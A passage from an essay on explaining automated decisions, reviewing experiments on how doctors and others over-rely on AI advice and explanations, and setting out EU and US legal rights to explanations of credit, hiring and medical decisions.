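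The general argument is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, they check if

`chance of catching an error × value of avoiding it > effort of checking`

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, and a loan officer would spend 30 minutes to avoid a wrong decision, then a check that always catches the error is worth up to 3 minutes per recommendation. Reading a two-line rule trace takes a few seconds, but reading twenty pages of a language model's reasoning would take far longer than that.

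Later experiments in the series support this account. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation took less effort to check and when a right answer earned them more money. Written directions for a medium maze ("left, up, right" and so on) were no better than no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation was as much work as doing the task. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from an AI's list of calories per ingredient, since they would have to guess those too.

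This seems right, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. The explanations helped there because they made the answer itself easy to check. If the suggested route goes through a wall, it is wrong. Few explanations of real decisions offer anything like that. A Shapley value of −20 for missed payments may be quick to read, but it doesn't let the officer verify that the applicant would fail to repay. Similarly, the bones on the X-ray were easy to see, but that didn't make the answer easy to check.

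Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. Participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by asking users what they preferred might well have picked a worse one.

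### Written reasoning for radiologists

A language model's written reasoning takes longer to read than a heatmap, but a doctor can compare it with the patient's scan. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to diagnose each case in their own words. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

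| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

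Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists to spot the model's errors. Their comparison with ranked diagnoses supports this, and they suggest that a list of five options may discourage people from thinking of a sixth. But radiologists who saw reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis with almost no reasoning. Whether the reasoning was correct also seemed to matter little. When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it contained errors.

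Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when asked to reason step by step than in the plain format. The reasoning group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. But when the researchers looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, the advantage over the other formats disappeared. Accuracy was 94% with reasoning, 96% with ranked diagnoses and 90% with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues fairly object that this removes the cases where the format could matter most. The experiment is good evidence that doctors do better with this kind of output, but much weaker evidence that they do better because they read the reasoning.

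The model alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists, like the loan officer, could have improved simply by agreeing with it more often. They rated the formats as about equally helpful.

A reader who does examine the reasoning may judge it by the wrong qualities. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to flawed reasoning about moral scenarios, cites evidence that users often rely on surface plausibility instead of correctness, and that length alone can inflate trust. Language models are good at producing long explanations that seem plausible.

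### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the reader can compare the claim with the passage. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries used citations. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, then gave their final answer.

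Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. To see how they had used the advice, Chanda and colleagues looked at two situations in which it could change the result:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the model | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
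| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept their own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when one did. The cited passages may have been about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Judging support was still useful overall, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of those where they didn't. An apparently supportive citation therefore deserves some weight, but these physicians seem to have given it too much.

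The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from about 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't control which citations seemed supportive. A physician who already doubted their own answer might read a passage more generously and also be readier to switch, so the citation may not have caused the change. The study had no group that saw the model's answer without citations, and none that simply got a second look at the question. The 11.8-point rise therefore can't be credited to the citations, or even entirely to the model.

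Other evidence makes a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite experiments in which non-experts reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also notes that citations can raise trust when the support is weak, but adds that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers. Both effects are possible because a citation exposes an error only if someone reads the source carefully. Less careful readers could easily trust unsupported claims from the web-searching models that often cited relevant pages without support for those claims.

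### Training and experience

Clinicians trained in using AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. They worked through six invented cases and had the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% used. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions.

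Experience helps somewhat more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures give an idea of how strong an effect an explanation would have to counteract, though they don't measure whether explanations do so.

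### Where the evidence is missing

Almost all of these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of cases with no one's health or money at stake. Real stakes might make people more careful, as higher pay did in the mazes, but real workloads could make them less careful by leaving less time to check. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate every citation before they could continue, with the relevant sentences already highlighted, whereas a busy doctor may never open the source.

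Study conditions can also differ from practice in simpler ways. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers viewed X-rays on their own devices and couldn't go back to an earlier image while working on an examination. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected. A more realistic recent study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested spoken consultations in which the AI made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information, but the patients were simulated.

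Researchers also have to make errors common enough to study. Three in ten of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and half the models' advice in Jabbour and colleagues' main comparison was biased. With a current language model, a user might see a hundred good answers before a bad one. If ten correct suggestions are enough to establish credibility, a hundred could make people stop checking altogether, but a half-hour experiment is too short to show whether this happens.

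It is also unclear how far results from studies of doctors apply to other professions. A radiologist can compare a model's reasoning with the scan. A loan officer can check the applicant's debts and missed payments, but cannot check whether the applicant would repay, and after a refusal may never find out.

All of these experiments studied people who use advice rather than people affected by a decision. Joint accuracy is of little use for studying refused loan applicants, because they don't make the decision. Researchers could instead plant an error in an applicant's file and count how many participants find it with each kind of explanation. Trust would also be a poor measure, because an applicant who trusts a mistaken refusal has less reason to challenge it.

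## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

The law largely determines what a refused applicant can find out about the decision. Three EU laws now give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, though the duty to explain does not always fall on the same organisation. The United States has narrower rules for credit and medical software.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

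An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the agency had assessed her, and the dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

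CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had complied, even though the agency had sent CK nothing new.

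CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when a score treats everyone in their thirties alike

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information. The agency would have to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

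The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the information the agency sent CK apparently did not describe the calculation behind the refusal. That information showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month.

### What counts as meaningful information

A Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" requires. On 27 February 2025, the CJEU answered that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that the regulation mentions one explicitly only in recital 71, in its preamble. The judges relied on the law's purpose, reasoning that people can't properly exercise their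 GDPR right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

Under this duty, a company must enable the person to understand which of their data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used that data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Sending an applicant a network's weights therefore doesn't meet the duty, and a printout of MYCIN's entire history tree probably wouldn't either. The duty applies even when the calculation is complicated.

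The judges also suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. They left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK.

Giving only a counterfactual seems a risky way to comply. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debts had been 10,000 instead of 15,000. This can be true even if the score also uses the applicant's postcode, which the explanation doesn't mention. The lender would be safer if it also listed the data it used.

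The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it told her about, it must explain how it reached the real one. But the judgment does not adopt the expert's list or say how CK could test an explanation herself. Her right to check her data for accuracy comes from a different part of Article 15, so an applicant whose bank wrongly recorded a missed payment should ask for the data as well as the explanation.

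### Trade secrets and human sign-off

The CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

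National courts had previously required less. Górski cites rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the weight each factor carries across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual, because income might carry half the weight overall even if credit history decided that person's application.

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the CJEU read this condition broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency can therefore owe an explanation to a customer it never dealt with. A lender whose officers confirm every refusal within seconds would probably also struggle to argue that a person had made the decision.

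### The new rules for consumer credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids most of that argument because Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The directive's provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles.

Here the lender owes the duty to the consumer, who can give their own view, ask for a person to intervene, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The consumer can also ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision.

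Górski points out that "logic" could still mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. The CK judgment does not directly interpret the directive, but it is a useful guide to what "logic" means there because the GDPR uses similar wording.

Article 18(3) may matter just as much. It requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If the lender in Kroll's example admitted that its model judged borrowers by their clothes, that explanation would be good evidence that the lender had broken this rule.

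### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make a decision. The person affected can ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers most of the "high-risk" uses in Annex III, including recruitment, credit assessment, and life and health insurance. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

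The right also applies when a person makes the decision with software's help. If a recruiter rejects someone after reading an AI system's ranking, the candidate can ask how the ranking affected the decision. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for loans. Its overlap with the GDPR has also become an open question since the CK judgment, and Radtke examines it in *Right to explanation*. *Déjà vu?* compares the two laws and concludes that Article 86 adds protection. It probably adds the most outside lending, when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help.

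It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the logging duty and the other main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The postponement covers parts of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. On that reading, the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part.

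A transitional rule makes an early start for Article 86 even more doubtful. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this rule would stop a candidate rejected today from using Article 86, because every existing recruitment tool predates December 2027. A private company that never significantly changed its tool's design might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

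### Two American rules

US lenders had to explain credit refusals long before machine learning reached the loan market. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

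The rule also requires less than the European ones because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" can be a sufficient reason.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose which reasons to give. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant scored furthest below all applicants. Shapley values also depend on this choice of reference. If most people who narrowly pass earn about 30,000, as the loan applicant does, income will not appear among the applicant's reasons under the first method, but it may under the second.

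The other rule sets a condition that makers of medical decision-support software must meet for the software to be exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must support health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so a network that reads X-rays would not qualify even with a better heatmap.

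There is a good case that a guideline system meets the test if it shows the patient's facts, the rule it applied and the published source of that rule. The case is weaker for MYCIN, because its printed rules left out the medical reasons behind them. The test also concerns what professionals are able to review, not what they review in practice when they are busy. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians could read the cited passages, but wrong answers still often persuaded them.

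### Which accounts could satisfy which duties

These laws generally let the organisation choose the explanation technique. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's demands into properties of an explanation, such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It marks each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, then ranks explanation methods against the result. The table below is a rougher comparison across all five rules, and some of its matches are debatable.

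| Duty | Rule trace | Attribution | Counterfactual | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: procedure actually applied | Yes, if short and in plain words | Partly: shows which data counted | Possibly enough for a credit profile | No, but helps to prove what was applied |
| Credit directive: logic, risks, significance and effects | Yes, with the risks added | Partly | Partly: shows an effect but little of the logic | No |
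| AI Act: system's role and main elements of the decision | Yes for the main elements | Partly | Partly | Useful for showing the system's role |
| US credit: specific principal reasons | Yes | Yes, if faithful | Weak: a helpful change may not be a main reason | No |
| FDA: basis a professional can review | Yes, with the source of each rule | Weak | Weak | No |

The lender with two rules has the easiest task. It could write: "You have missed two payments and owe more than 10,000, so we class the loan as high risk. We refuse high-risk loans to people who earn under 35,000." This letter gives the data, the procedure and the specific reasons, and the applicant can work out the counterfactuals from it.

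A lender that uses a neural network would have to combine several kinds of explanation. It could list the inputs, test a few realistic changes to them and report which ones reverse the decision. For an American applicant, it would also need an attribution method to select the principal reasons, and the reasons selected would depend on the reference point the lender chose for comparison.

Sending applicants a language model's written reasoning carries a legal risk because the text may leave out something that influenced the answer, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid experiment. Even if every sentence is true, an explanation with such an omission may fail to describe the procedure "actually applied".

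### Górski's case for justification

Górski, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, argues that even accurate technical explanations are unsuitable for consumers, because engineers developed them to improve models. A lender that gives an applicant a list of weights formally complies with the law, but the applicant can rarely do anything with the list. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". The argument draws partly on studies in which lawyers saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret highlighted passages of text.

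The alternative is a justification. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A judge doesn't have to report their initial intuitions but must set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument from them to the ruling. A judge can't justify a ruling just by writing that an expert witness decided it, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score it bought.

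For a loan, this would mean stating the facts of the case, the legal and contractual terms that apply, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. Górski finds some backing for this in guidelines that EU data protection authorities have endorsed. Under these guidelines, companies should say which categories of data they used and why they consider each one pertinent. The two-rule lender's letter fails on this point because it lacks what Clancey would have called support, a reason for setting the limit at 35,000.

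Other recent work raises similar doubts. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning do not match. In 2026, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed research meant to connect the law with explainable AI and found that most of it fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles.

Górski is right that applicants need grounds they can dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of counterfactuals and LIME. But people accept a judge's written reasons without knowing the private ones partly because a higher court can overturn a ruling whose reasons don't hold up. This weakens the comparison with judges, because under the credit directive the refused applicant asks the lender to review its own decision.

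A sound justification may also have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. That risk would grow if language models wrote the justifications, as Górski suggests they eventually could with the support of a layer of logical rules. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which rules out a justification that merely sounds right. The applicant therefore needs a faithful account of which factors affected the decision, as well as a reason why those factors should matter.

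### Technical explanations for regulators and developers

Górski still accepts that engineers can use technical explanations to look for bugs and biases. A lender that has never examined its own model would also find it hard to justify the model's decisions.

Regulators need technical detail to check that systems comply with the law. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) interprets much of the draft AI Act's transparency requirement as serving this purpose. On this reading, a system should be explainable enough for its provider to assess compliance and for the authorities to check it later if necessary. The final Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code in some circumstances, and the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work.

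These powers matter because a company can deceive a regulator who sees only its explanations, as Slack and colleagues showed with LIME and SHAP. With access to the model and its data, the regulator can run its own tests.

The trade-secret procedure in the CK judgment depends on the same kind of expertise. Most customers would have no use for a formula, but a court's expert may need it. In CK's case, the expert could use it to recalculate her score and find out whether the agency's "equal weighting" had produced the refusal.
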